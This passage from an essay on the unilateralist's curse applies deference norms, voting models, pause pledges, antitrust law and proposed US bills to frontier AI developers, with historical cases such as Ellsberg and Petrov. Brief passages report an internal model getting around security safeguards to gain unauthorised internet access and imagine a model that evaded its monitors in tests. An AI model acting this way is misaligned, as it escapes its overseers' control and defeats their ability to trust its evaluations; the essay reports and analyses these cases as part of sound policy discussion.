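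Building the lead also takes time away from preparation. Carlsmith points out that if everyone races to build a lead they can use up later, nobody may get much of one. Suppose the coalition's efforts bring the dangerous level of capability eight months closer and give the coalition a six-month lead. The coalition gains six months of research with better tools, but the world loses eight months it could have used to prepare or negotiate.

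Self-serving error would push most of these estimates in the same direction. A developer that wants to continue has a motive to see its rivals as reckless and its own work as safe. It may overestimate the lead when explaining why Plan C would work and underestimate it when asked to pause today. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes people whose real motive is status and who persuade themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. In its account, sincere people in the same communities then adopt the belief and become reluctant to support a pause. The post admits that this picture is oversimplified, but if it is even partly right, the agreement of sincere colleagues gives a developer little reassurance.

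### Three groups that each think themselves the safest

Suppose three groups, X, Y and Z, are equally dangerous. Whichever wins the race, the chance of disaster is 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3. Each group judges the others correctly but halves its own odds to 1 to 3, so it believes its own risk is only 25 percent. X concludes that leaving the race would raise the danger from 25 to 40 percent, and decides that it has a duty to stay. Y and Z reach the same conclusion about themselves.

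Suppose that staying ahead forces each group to skip a year of safety work that would have lowered the risk to 20 percent. The groups are equally dangerous, so it doesn't matter which one wins, but each thinks its own victory would lower the risk by 15 percentage points. Their race doubles the risk from 20 to 40 percent. X can't fix this by leaving, because Y and Z would keep racing. Slowing down would help only if all three did it together, which is hard to arrange while each thinks the other two are the problem.

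This can happen without bias, though less often. Suppose each group estimates all three risks with independent errors that typically change the odds by a factor of two.

| How each group sees its own odds of disaster | A given group thinks itself safest | At least two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without bias | 33% | 26% | 4% |
| At half their true value | 63% | 70% | 25% |
| At a quarter of their true value | 87% | 95% | 65% |

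With moderate flattery, then, two or more groups will usually each believe that the world is safest in their own hands. All of them would endorse Plan C, and each would name itself as the leader.

One of the three may be right that it is the safest. Suppose X initially thinks it is equally likely to be no safer than the others or to have half their odds of disaster. It then studies the question and concludes that it is the safest. If X knew its estimates were unbiased, that conclusion would raise the chance that it is safer from 50 to 66 percent. With the moderate bias in the table, the chance rises only to 58 percent, because X would probably have reached the same conclusion even if it were no safer. Learning that Y and Z are just as sure of themselves should make X suspect that the bias is common. X would learn more from an outsider who tested all three groups' systems in the same way.

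## Norms of deference and who should decide

If several developers can each sincerely believe they are the safest, they need a rule about whose judgment settles the matter. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to carry out or spoil an initiative alone. The reduction should be large enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. This is a standard for the group's expected behavior over many decisions, so five developers can all follow it and still make a mistake about a particular launch.

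### Three ways to comply

Developers can try to resolve their disagreement by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. They can't do this if they don't know who the others are, and they may not want to if the information is dangerous. Even people who have read the same briefings and discussed them at length often disagree about whether a project is worthwhile.

Developers can also assume that their own choice will decide whether the action happens, and set themselves a higher bar for acting. This bar was about 1.13 for five developers, although few people could calculate it reliably.

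Deference is less demanding because E can still believe and say that the launch is a good idea while leaving the decision to the group. Bostrom and his co-authors call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Keeping its own opinion is useful because if E just echoed the majority, the next vote would not reflect what E knows.

Different moral theories can support a norm of deference. Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the set of rules that would work best if people generally accepted them, could include the norm in that set. Someone who thinks developers should simply do whatever serves the common good could treat it as a practical aid, since developers who follow it will make fewer mistakes.

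### How the norms perform with five developers

Bostrom and colleagues compare several rules for five actors whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The percentages below follow from their assumptions. The last column also assumes that initiatives' true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Perfect knowledge would then gain 0.40 units per decision.

| Rule for five developers | A launch worth −1 goes ahead | A launch worth +1 does not | Average gain |
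|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Each waits for an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| All pool their estimates | 1% | 1% | 0.36 |

Under the norm of one chosen member, an arbitrary person, such as the tallest of those able to act, decides for everyone. This requires only that they all know who is tallest. The group then has no bias towards action, because the tallest member is as likely to underrate an initiative as to overrate it, but nothing corrects that member's mistakes. If the chosen developer is careless, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, a launch worth −1 goes ahead 31 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues think people are very unlikely to accept such a norm. Developers might more readily let the leading company decide, but that choice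 isn't arbitrary, since a company can take the lead by cutting safety work.

A second norm is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if universal deference to them would remove the bias. People already accept many of these institutions, which makes this norm easier to adopt than a new one. The institutions need not have legal force. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help to make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice about publishing them. The comparison has no figure for this norm because its performance depends on the institution. The norm can fail if the institution is biased or if no institution covers the case.

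If no suitable institution exists, developers can promote a majority vote among those able to act, obey the result and encourage others to do the same. A vote does almost as well as pooling all the estimates, and one wildly optimistic voter can't swing it. But the developers have to find one another, agree on the question and trust one another to comply. A vote also fails when most voters share the same error.

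If voting is impossible, a developer can imagine the vote and act only if it thinks a majority would be in favour. With perfect predictions, this gives the same result as a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that people overestimate how far others agree with them, but still expect the norm to reduce the curse somewhat. How much it helps depends heavily on how accurate the predictions are. If each of the five developers predicts every other developer's opinion correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, then in 38 percent of cases at least one concludes that it should carry out a launch worth −1. At 90 percent accuracy, this falls to 20 percent. The developer that most misjudges the others' opinions now decides, so a weaker form of the curse remains. Adding a rule that no developer should act against its own judgment would reduce the 38 percent to 20 percent.

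Bostrom and colleagues expect the best approach to be a mixture of norms that depends on which laws exist and how easily the actors can communicate. For example, developers that know one another could hold a vote, while a developer that suspects a secret rival project would have to imagine how that rival would vote.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have created a new procedure of this kind at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975. Participants at the conference broadly agreed on guidelines for how the research should continue.

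The microbiologists could disagree about how great the danger was as long as they agreed that no individual scientist should settle the question before the meeting. The moratorium also had a clear purpose and an expected end, so a scientist who thought the risk was small gave up some months of work and could still argue for resuming it.

The conference participants decided by consensus, not by majority vote. In the basic model, requiring everyone's agreement encourages spoiling. But the participants could also change the initiative, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't allow. If strict laboratory precautions turn an experiment worth −1 into one worth +0.5, a scientist who opposed the original experiment can honestly support the safer one.

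AI developers would find this harder to copy because the microbiologists belonged to one national profession, while the leading AI developers are competing companies in at least two countries. The microbiologists' success shows that researchers can stop before anyone has proved their work dangerous, if enough of them expect the others to stop too. But a single success can't show how often a voluntary moratorium would hold.

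### Who should vote

One advantage of a vote among those able to act is that the voters are usually easy to identify. But the vote leaves out organisations that chose not to build AI. A majority of five developers from the most optimistic quarter wrongly approved a launch worth −1 in 39 percent of cases. Adding six outside judges with no special enthusiasm for AI would cut wrongful approvals to about 5 percent, if the judges were as accurate as ordinary developers.

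Including all competent judges would therefore probably improve the decision. But somebody would have to define competence, and the developers would have a stake in how it was defined. If only people with access to the most advanced models counted as competent, the vote would go back to the developers and their chosen partners.

The case for including everyone affected is partly moral. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could carry out an initiative. Two of them favour it, but almost all the millions of people it would affect think it is harmful. Even if those millions are no better than the actors at estimating its value, it seems wrong for two actors to impose it on them. Pettigrew's argument about the climbers also supports asking the people affected, because their attitudes to risk should influence the choice.

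Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles*, OpenAI's current statement of principles, that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI and that AI companies shouldn't make them alone, but he doesn't describe a process for doing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei wants to slow the race while running the company that is winning it.

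There is also an argument for excluding some capable actors from the vote. Suppose four of five nations agree to obey a majority vote on a geoengineering project, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it would be unfair for the fifth nation to influence the others without accepting the same sacrifice, and that excluding it might encourage nations to comply. In the five-actor model, however, excluding it wouldn't change how often the project happens. If the fifth nation favours the project, it acts anyway, and if it opposes the project, three of the other four have to be in favour under either rule. A project worth −1 goes ahead 17 percent of the time in both cases, compared with 3 percent if all five comply and 58 percent if each acts on its own judgment. Deference by four nations therefore removes much of the risk, and most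 of what remains comes from the fifth.

### Deferring to national law

If five developers in one country all obey a national regulator that is as accurate as one developer, the chance of a launch worth −1 falls from 58 to 16 percent. If they work in two countries whose regulators judge independently, the chance is 29 percent, because a launch needs approval from only the more permissive government. With five countries, the chance is 58 percent again. If two governments both had to approve, the chance would be under 3 percent, which is the attraction of an agreement such as the halt MIRI proposes.

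Rivalry between countries makes governments more permissive than honest error alone would. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei accepts a version of this constraint. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, because beyond that the unrestrained projects would pull ahead. A law that restrains only domestic developers is therefore limited by what the least restrained capable country does.

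### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known promise of deference by an AI developer. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

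If every developer kept such a promise, the race would end with one chosen developer making the decisions. The others would no longer have a reason to cut safety work to win, but the leader's errors would go uncorrected unless its helpers could also overrule it. The promise also depends on OpenAI's opinion of its rivals. A developer that thinks it is the safest can always decide that the project ahead of it isn't careful enough to deserve its help.

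It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The charter was on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause unchanged. But the principles that Altman published in April mention neither the clause nor the charter, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it continues, but he specifies no trigger for this and does not promise that OpenAI will stop competing. He also says that OpenAI will be transparent about changes to its principles, so it ought to state whether it has withdrawn this promise.

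OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, although the condition that would trigger it no longer looks remote. Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of the arrival of AGI in September 2026, when Anthropic was also at the frontier.

### Promises that depend on rivals

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The company wants several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. It doesn't promise to pause alone, arguing that this would change which company leads without creating the wider process of deliberation that the world lacks.

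Developers may all sincerely offer to pause if the others do, and still none may pause, because each can wait for the others. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling on all developers to stop large training runs for six months, and none did. These offers become useful once somebody can check compliance and announce that the conditions have been met.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown or give anyone authority over a developer.

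The statement's main contribution is to make its signatories' opinions public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. This supports information sharing, since a developer can no longer easily assume that its competitors' staff see no danger. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved.

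### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
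3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to only the first step without waiting for others. Amodei says parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support, and the third is a task for governments. Under pacing, which he distinguishes from halting, developers would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe.

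The other leading developers responded within hours. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right", that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeals would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

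There had already been some agreement on a direction. In July, Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, had found that plans by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all supported independent testing and a US-led body, but differed on the US government's role. This difference concerns who should decide, which a norm of deference has to settle.

### What developers have carried out

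By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank regulator, though, the evaluators can only report what they find and can't order the company to change what it does.

Good information can still help. Suppose an evaluator estimates the value of each launch as accurately as a developer does, with independent errors, and all five developers give its estimate the same weight as their own. The chance that at least one carries out a launch worth −1 then falls from 58 to 24 percent. This improvement depends on developers taking the evaluator seriously when it disagrees with them, which the arrangement doesn't force them to do.

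Both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also delayed some work on their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic later postponed a training run until January, though not in response to an incident. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic is moving over 100 staff to safety work.

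Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The gap is consistent with Amodei's view that a company can exercise more restraint when its rivals face the same rule. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't see these measures as a large sacrifice.

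On 29 September, six AI developers signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. A board can stop its own company from launching, but it can't restrain another company whose board is more optimistic.

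### Why competitors can't simply agree to stop

A binding vote among developers would do well in the five-actor comparison, but it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few kinds without considering their justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example of those few kinds, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

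He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have met defined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
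- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still reduces another company's output.
- If they formally agree with one another to pause, a court might condemn the agreement without hearing the safety argument.

The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement. An imagined vote or a higher bar for acting is legally much safer than a real vote, because each developer can adopt either one separately. Irving's pause also begins without an agreement, though others might create one by negotiating terms when they join.

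A good safety argument might not protect a pause even if a court agreed to consider it. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders. Companies would still face years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

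Federal competition authorities have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and new guidelines could reduce the uncertainty. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, they could all stop without conspiring with one another. He doesn't want a general exemption, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

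### Bills that would let the government block a release

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

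The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Transformer adds that the draft would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It also reports that most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

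Amodei supports a power of this kind, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that in November he suggested the government should be able to block training as well as releases. But Anthropic also circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Barnett had proposed testing developers' sincerity by whether they lobby for limits on the whole industry. On Hashim's reading, Anthropic lobbied for a law that would not restrain it much.

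The bills differ from most of the existing arrangements in who has the final decision.

| Arrangement | Who has the final decision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | OpenAI, which judges whether a rival deserves its help | Unclear, and never publicly invoked |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Under way at Anthropic |
| Waiting period before research use | The developer | On trial at Anthropic for 14 days |
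| White House accord | The developer | Signed by six companies, voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer, unless the government uses its emergency power | Draft for discussion |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | The government, which has to approve a release | Bill |

Requiring advance approval can stop many more harmful launches than an emergency power. Suppose that a regulator's errors have the same standard deviation as a developer's, and that at least one of five developers wants to carry out a launch worth −1 in 58 percent of cases. If the regulator has to approve the launch and does so whenever its own estimate is positive, the launch goes ahead 9 percent of the time. If the regulator steps in only when its estimate is below −2, which would count as an emergency, the launch goes ahead 49 percent of the time. An emergency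 power is better suited to obvious disasters than to moderately harmful launches, which have the highest expected loss in the basic model. The regulator also has to use it before a developer publishes a model's weights.

One drawback of advance approval is that this regulator would wrongly block a launch worth +1 in 16 percent of cases. Better tests would reduce both errors. If the standard deviation of the regulator's errors were half as large, the harmful launch would go ahead about 1 percent of the time and the beneficial one would fail to go ahead about 2 percent of the time. A regulator that relied on the developer's own tests would do worse than these figures suggest, because it would share the developer's mistakes.

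Giving several authorities a veto would bring back spoiling. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want states to be free to go further. If three states required their own approval, and each judged independently and as accurately as the federal regulator in the first example, then half the time at least one of the four authorities would block a launch worth +1. The authorities could make this less likely by sharing tests, or by agreeing that one state's objection leads to a joint review instead of an automatic ban.

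## When acting alone was right

The caution that would have kept rabbits out of Australia might also have silenced people whom later generations admire. Bostrom and colleagues admit that, judging by history, it is "not at all clear" that following the principle of conformity would have made things better. Mavericks and dissidents often began what most people now regard as progress, despite hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them.

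*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. It cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as people who did great good by acting alone, and argues that loyalty, punishment and conformity already discourage dissent enough. It says people who oppose a step should point to the specific harm it would do, instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone. The essay accepts that weapons technology needs particular caution, but argues that everybody understands those risks and altruists rarely cause them. The hydrogen bomb case counts against this, since the staff of *The Progressive* understood the risk and published anyway.

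Schindler and Tubman don't fit the model well. Nazis and slaveholders wanted to stop them, and their opposition was no evidence about the common good. Ellsberg, Petrov and Semmelweis are more instructive cases, because at least some of the people who disagreed with them, or might have, were honest.

### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, helped write a secret history of the Vietnam War for the US defence secretary and leaked it to the press in 1971. Few others could have done so. The Pentagon made only fifteen copies, according to the website Famous Trials, and UMass's *Wouldn't you go to prison to help end this war?* describes him as one of very few people who had read all 7,000 pages.

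Most of his peers would probably have voted against him. Leslie Gelb, who ran the study, says in WNYC Studios' *What The Press Missed About the Pentagon Papers* that almost everybody in government thought the war was going badly, but very few opposed it outright. They believed that if Vietnam fell, the rest of Asia would follow.

But their silence was weak evidence against publication, because leaking could mean prison. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years until a judge dismissed the case over the government's crimes. He had also spent more than a year asking others to act. The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers* (2023) recounts that he approached Senator J. William Fulbright in November 1969 and three more senators in early 1971. None would make the papers public. Fulbright feared the consequences of using stolen secrets, a concern that had little to do with whether the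 public should know them.

Gelb had a more relevant objection, that readers would mistake the papers for a definitive history, although his team had interviewed nobody, and would conclude that American leaders had simply lied. He thought the papers showed some lies but mostly ignorance and sincere belief.

Nobody could undo the publication, but Ellsberg limited the damage it could do. According to University of Texas Press, he kept back four volumes about peace negotiations, which he conceded were especially sensitive. The government's lawyer, Erwin Griswold, told the Supreme Court that some of the other material would cause "great and irreparable harm". But in 1989 Griswold wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" to national security from the publication, as quoted by the National Security Archive.

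The benefits are harder to judge. In POV's *The Pentagon Papers, Daniel Ellsberg and The New York Times Panel Discussion*, Ellsberg recalls that by 1970 he had little hope that releasing the papers would help, because they dealt with earlier presidents and Nixon was committed to the war. The leak did help force Nixon from office, but only because Nixon responded with burglaries that Ellsberg could not have foreseen.

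Ellsberg also lost control of the secret, because at each stage the least cautious person decided what happened next. In August 1970 he lent about 1,000 pages to researchers at a Washington think tank, on condition that they not quote the pages or reveal that they had them. One of them, Marcus Raskin, thought Ellsberg was being too cautious, and the researchers gave a copy to the *New York Times* reporter Neil Sheehan without telling him. Sheehan later promised Ellsberg not to copy the full study, then copied it.

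### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) considers a catastrophe "extremely unlikely" even without him. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, several command centres stood above his, and Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before retaliating. Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch, as *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) also explains.

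Petrov still showed courage. The computer rated the warning highly reliable, and his crew's checks found no malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, that the satellite images did not confirm a launch, and that the system was new and prone to errors. But he wasn't a unilateralist in the model's sense, because he refused to endorse an alarm and gave an honest estimate to people who could overrule him.

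Podvig describes a less famous incident that fits the curse better. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One centre put its unit on alert, while the rest recognised the mistake. This did little harm because no centre could start a war by itself. It is good for many people to be able to block an act as terrible as a nuclear launch, because a mistaken refusal usually does much less harm than a mistaken launch.

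### Semmelweis and the maternity clinic

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at a Vienna maternity hospital, concluded that doctors were carrying deadly matter from autopsies to women in labour. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) point out in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* that he had permission for his trial. Starting in June, doctors and students washed their hands in chlorine before entering the clinic. About 7.8 percent of mothers had died from January to May, correcting for an apparent error in the records. The rate fell to 3.0 percent for the rest of the year and 1.3 percent in 1848. At the earlier rate, about 230 more women would have died in 1848 alone.

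Most professors rejected his theory. A Danish professor, Carl Levy, argued that such tiny amounts of matter couldn't kill and that the improvement was due to chance. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, also thought it was chance. They had some excuse, because the first published results covered only seven months of 1847, when one patient with an infected tumour had caused many deaths. Semmelweis didn't publish the better figures for 1848 until 1861. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* suggests that some doctors may also have resisted because the theory implied that they had been infecting their own patients.

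Europe's professors would have voted against Semmelweis, but he didn't need their approval to try handwashing in a single clinic. Other doctors could test the method themselves, and many adopted it while rejecting his explanation. Anyone who adopted it could also stop using it. After Semmelweis left Vienna in 1850, the clinic kept up the handwashing only half-heartedly, and in 1854 the death rate reached 9.1 percent.

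A safety technique for AI could spread in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the flipside of the curse: if one state finds a way to align AI and shares it, others will probably adopt it without being forced to, so only one state has to succeed.

### How far the record supports acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember acting alone as better than it was, because its successes are more memorable than its failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unilateral acts turn out well, and people remember 60 percent of the successes but only 2 percent of the failures. They would remember 30 successes and 19 failures, and conclude that dissenters are usually right. However, people also forget the failures of deference. For example, there is no list of the doctors who suspected the truth about childbed fever and kept quiet.

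Rare successes can outweigh common failures. If one act in twenty gains 30 units and each of the others loses 1, acting alone gains 0.55 units on average. But this depends on the losses staying small, and history is a poor guide to the largest possible loss because nobody would have survived to record an act that killed everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that consulting a wider group would change some verdicts. For example, many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg to publish. But outsiders can't assess a secret without learning it, so approaching a few senators was about the closest he could come to asking them. A dissenter can also abuse this argument by adding voters until he wins the vote, so it would be more honest to decide who should have a say before learning their views.

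Their best reply is that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm. Where other pressures suppress dissent too much, the curse pushes a group back towards the right amount of action. Suppose five actors fear punishment, so each acts only if it estimates an initiative's value at more than 2. An initiative worth +1 would then not happen 42 percent of the time. If all five raised their threshold by a further 1.13, which is the right increase for five actors without that fear, it would not happen 92 percent of the time.

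So the principle of conformity is bad advice for people who are already too afraid to act. Bostrom and colleagues think scholars before the Enlightenment may have been like this. In their view, science now rewards originality and has little bias against independence. AI companies are even further from Ellsberg's position, since a successful launch brings them money and prestige. Their employees are closer to it, because speaking out can end their careers.

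### What deference costs

The writer Sarah Constantin argues in *Against Multilateralism* (2019) that asking everyone's consent makes every action more expensive, including the good ones. One of her examples is releasing genetically altered mosquitoes that could wipe out malaria, which might work much faster and more cheaply than conventional aid. She would rather put targeted checks on harm:

- laws that punish specific harms
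- ways for people to protect themselves, such as free-speech rights for whistleblowers
- contracts that reward people for benefiting others

These checks suit most new technology. They work less well against a catastrophe, because punishment comes too late and nobody can opt out of an AI system that attacks the power grid. Constantin accepts that technology also produces weapons, and that whether humanity should become better or worse at getting things done "depends a lot on your threat scenario".

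The institution being deferred to may also be protecting itself. In 1848 a colleague persuaded the medical faculty to appoint a commission to evaluate Semmelweis's results. Klein, who wasn't a member, protested. A ministry then intervened, and the commission never started work. In *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, Ellsberg concluded from his time in government that top officials generally put re-election and avoiding blame ahead of preventing public harm. Griswold came to think that officials keep secrets mainly to avoid embarrassment. It makes little sense to let such officials decide whether the public should hear about their own failures.

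A large majority can also reflect very little evidence. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines that 90 percent of people take their opinion from one guru, while the rest follow many different gurus who all disagree with the first. Suppose three of those dissenting gurus judge independently and every guru is right 75 percent of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 9 to 1 that the minority is right.

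AI could make this problem worse. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who received advice from several AI systems, warns that people can mistake unanimity for reliability and that copied systems could create an "artificial majority". It also found that a single dissenting opinion encouraged people to reconsider.

Finally, deference takes time. Ellsberg told an interviewer in 2013, according to the radio station WFDD, that he had "wasted years" going through official channels, while more than 10,000 Americans and probably more than a million Vietnamese died. Those deaths can be attributed to the delay only to the extent that an earlier leak would have shortened the war. He most regretted not releasing documents in 1964 and 1965, when, he thought, a leak might have prevented the war.

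### Why a drastic step by a developer is different

Most of the dissent that people admire differs from the steps in AI development that worry them in three ways: whether others can reverse the action, how bad the worst outcome is, and whether anyone can correct a mistake in time.

| Act | Can others reverse it? | Worst plausible outcome | Can others correct a mistake in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
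| Handwashing in one clinic | Yes | Wasted effort | Yes |
| Petrov's report | Yes, his superiors could overrule him | A slower response to a real attack | Yes, with radar and other reports |
| Ellsberg's leak | No | Damage to diplomacy and intelligence | Partly, through public debate |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | No | Cyberattacks on vital services worldwide | Partly, if defenders are quick |
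| A pivotal act | No | Human extinction | No |

Ellsberg's leak shows that an irreversible act can be defensible if the possible harm is limited. A pivotal act fails on all three counts, so the leak does little to support one. A developer could reply that somebody else is about to destroy the world, but the examples of Petrov and Semmelweis do not strengthen that argument.

### An employee with a dangerous secret

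Disclosures by AI employees can fall on either side of this line. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). In October he told New York City lawmakers that AI companies were being "extremely reckless" (Jamaica Observer, 2026, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*). Resigning is a refusal to take part that leaves everyone else free to continue, and anyone who disagreed with his warning could challenge it.

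Other employees have kept their jobs and spoken to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who describe internal debates about models that many employees no longer think their companies can release safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Both companies say they are prepared to slow down for safety. An employee who shares these fears therefore can't assume that silent colleagues disagree, but should take seriously any colleagues who know the same facts and think the problems can be solved.

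Suppose an employee learns that an unreleased model evaded its monitors in tests, and that her company told the government the model had passed. Reporting this to the government is easy to defend. She can't withdraw the report, but an inspector can repeat the tests, and if she is wrong, the main harms are a delay and some damage to the company's reputation. If the government ignores her, she has a good case for telling the public that the model failed.

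Publishing the model's weights, or the method that made it so capable, would be very different because it would make the dangerous capability available to everyone. Many people may also be able to do it. If 1,000 employees know such a secret and each has a 0.2 percent chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is 86 percent. With 15 employees, it would be 3 percent. In deciding whether to publish, the employee is in the same position as the staff of *The Progressive*, and her good intentions don't make publication any safer.

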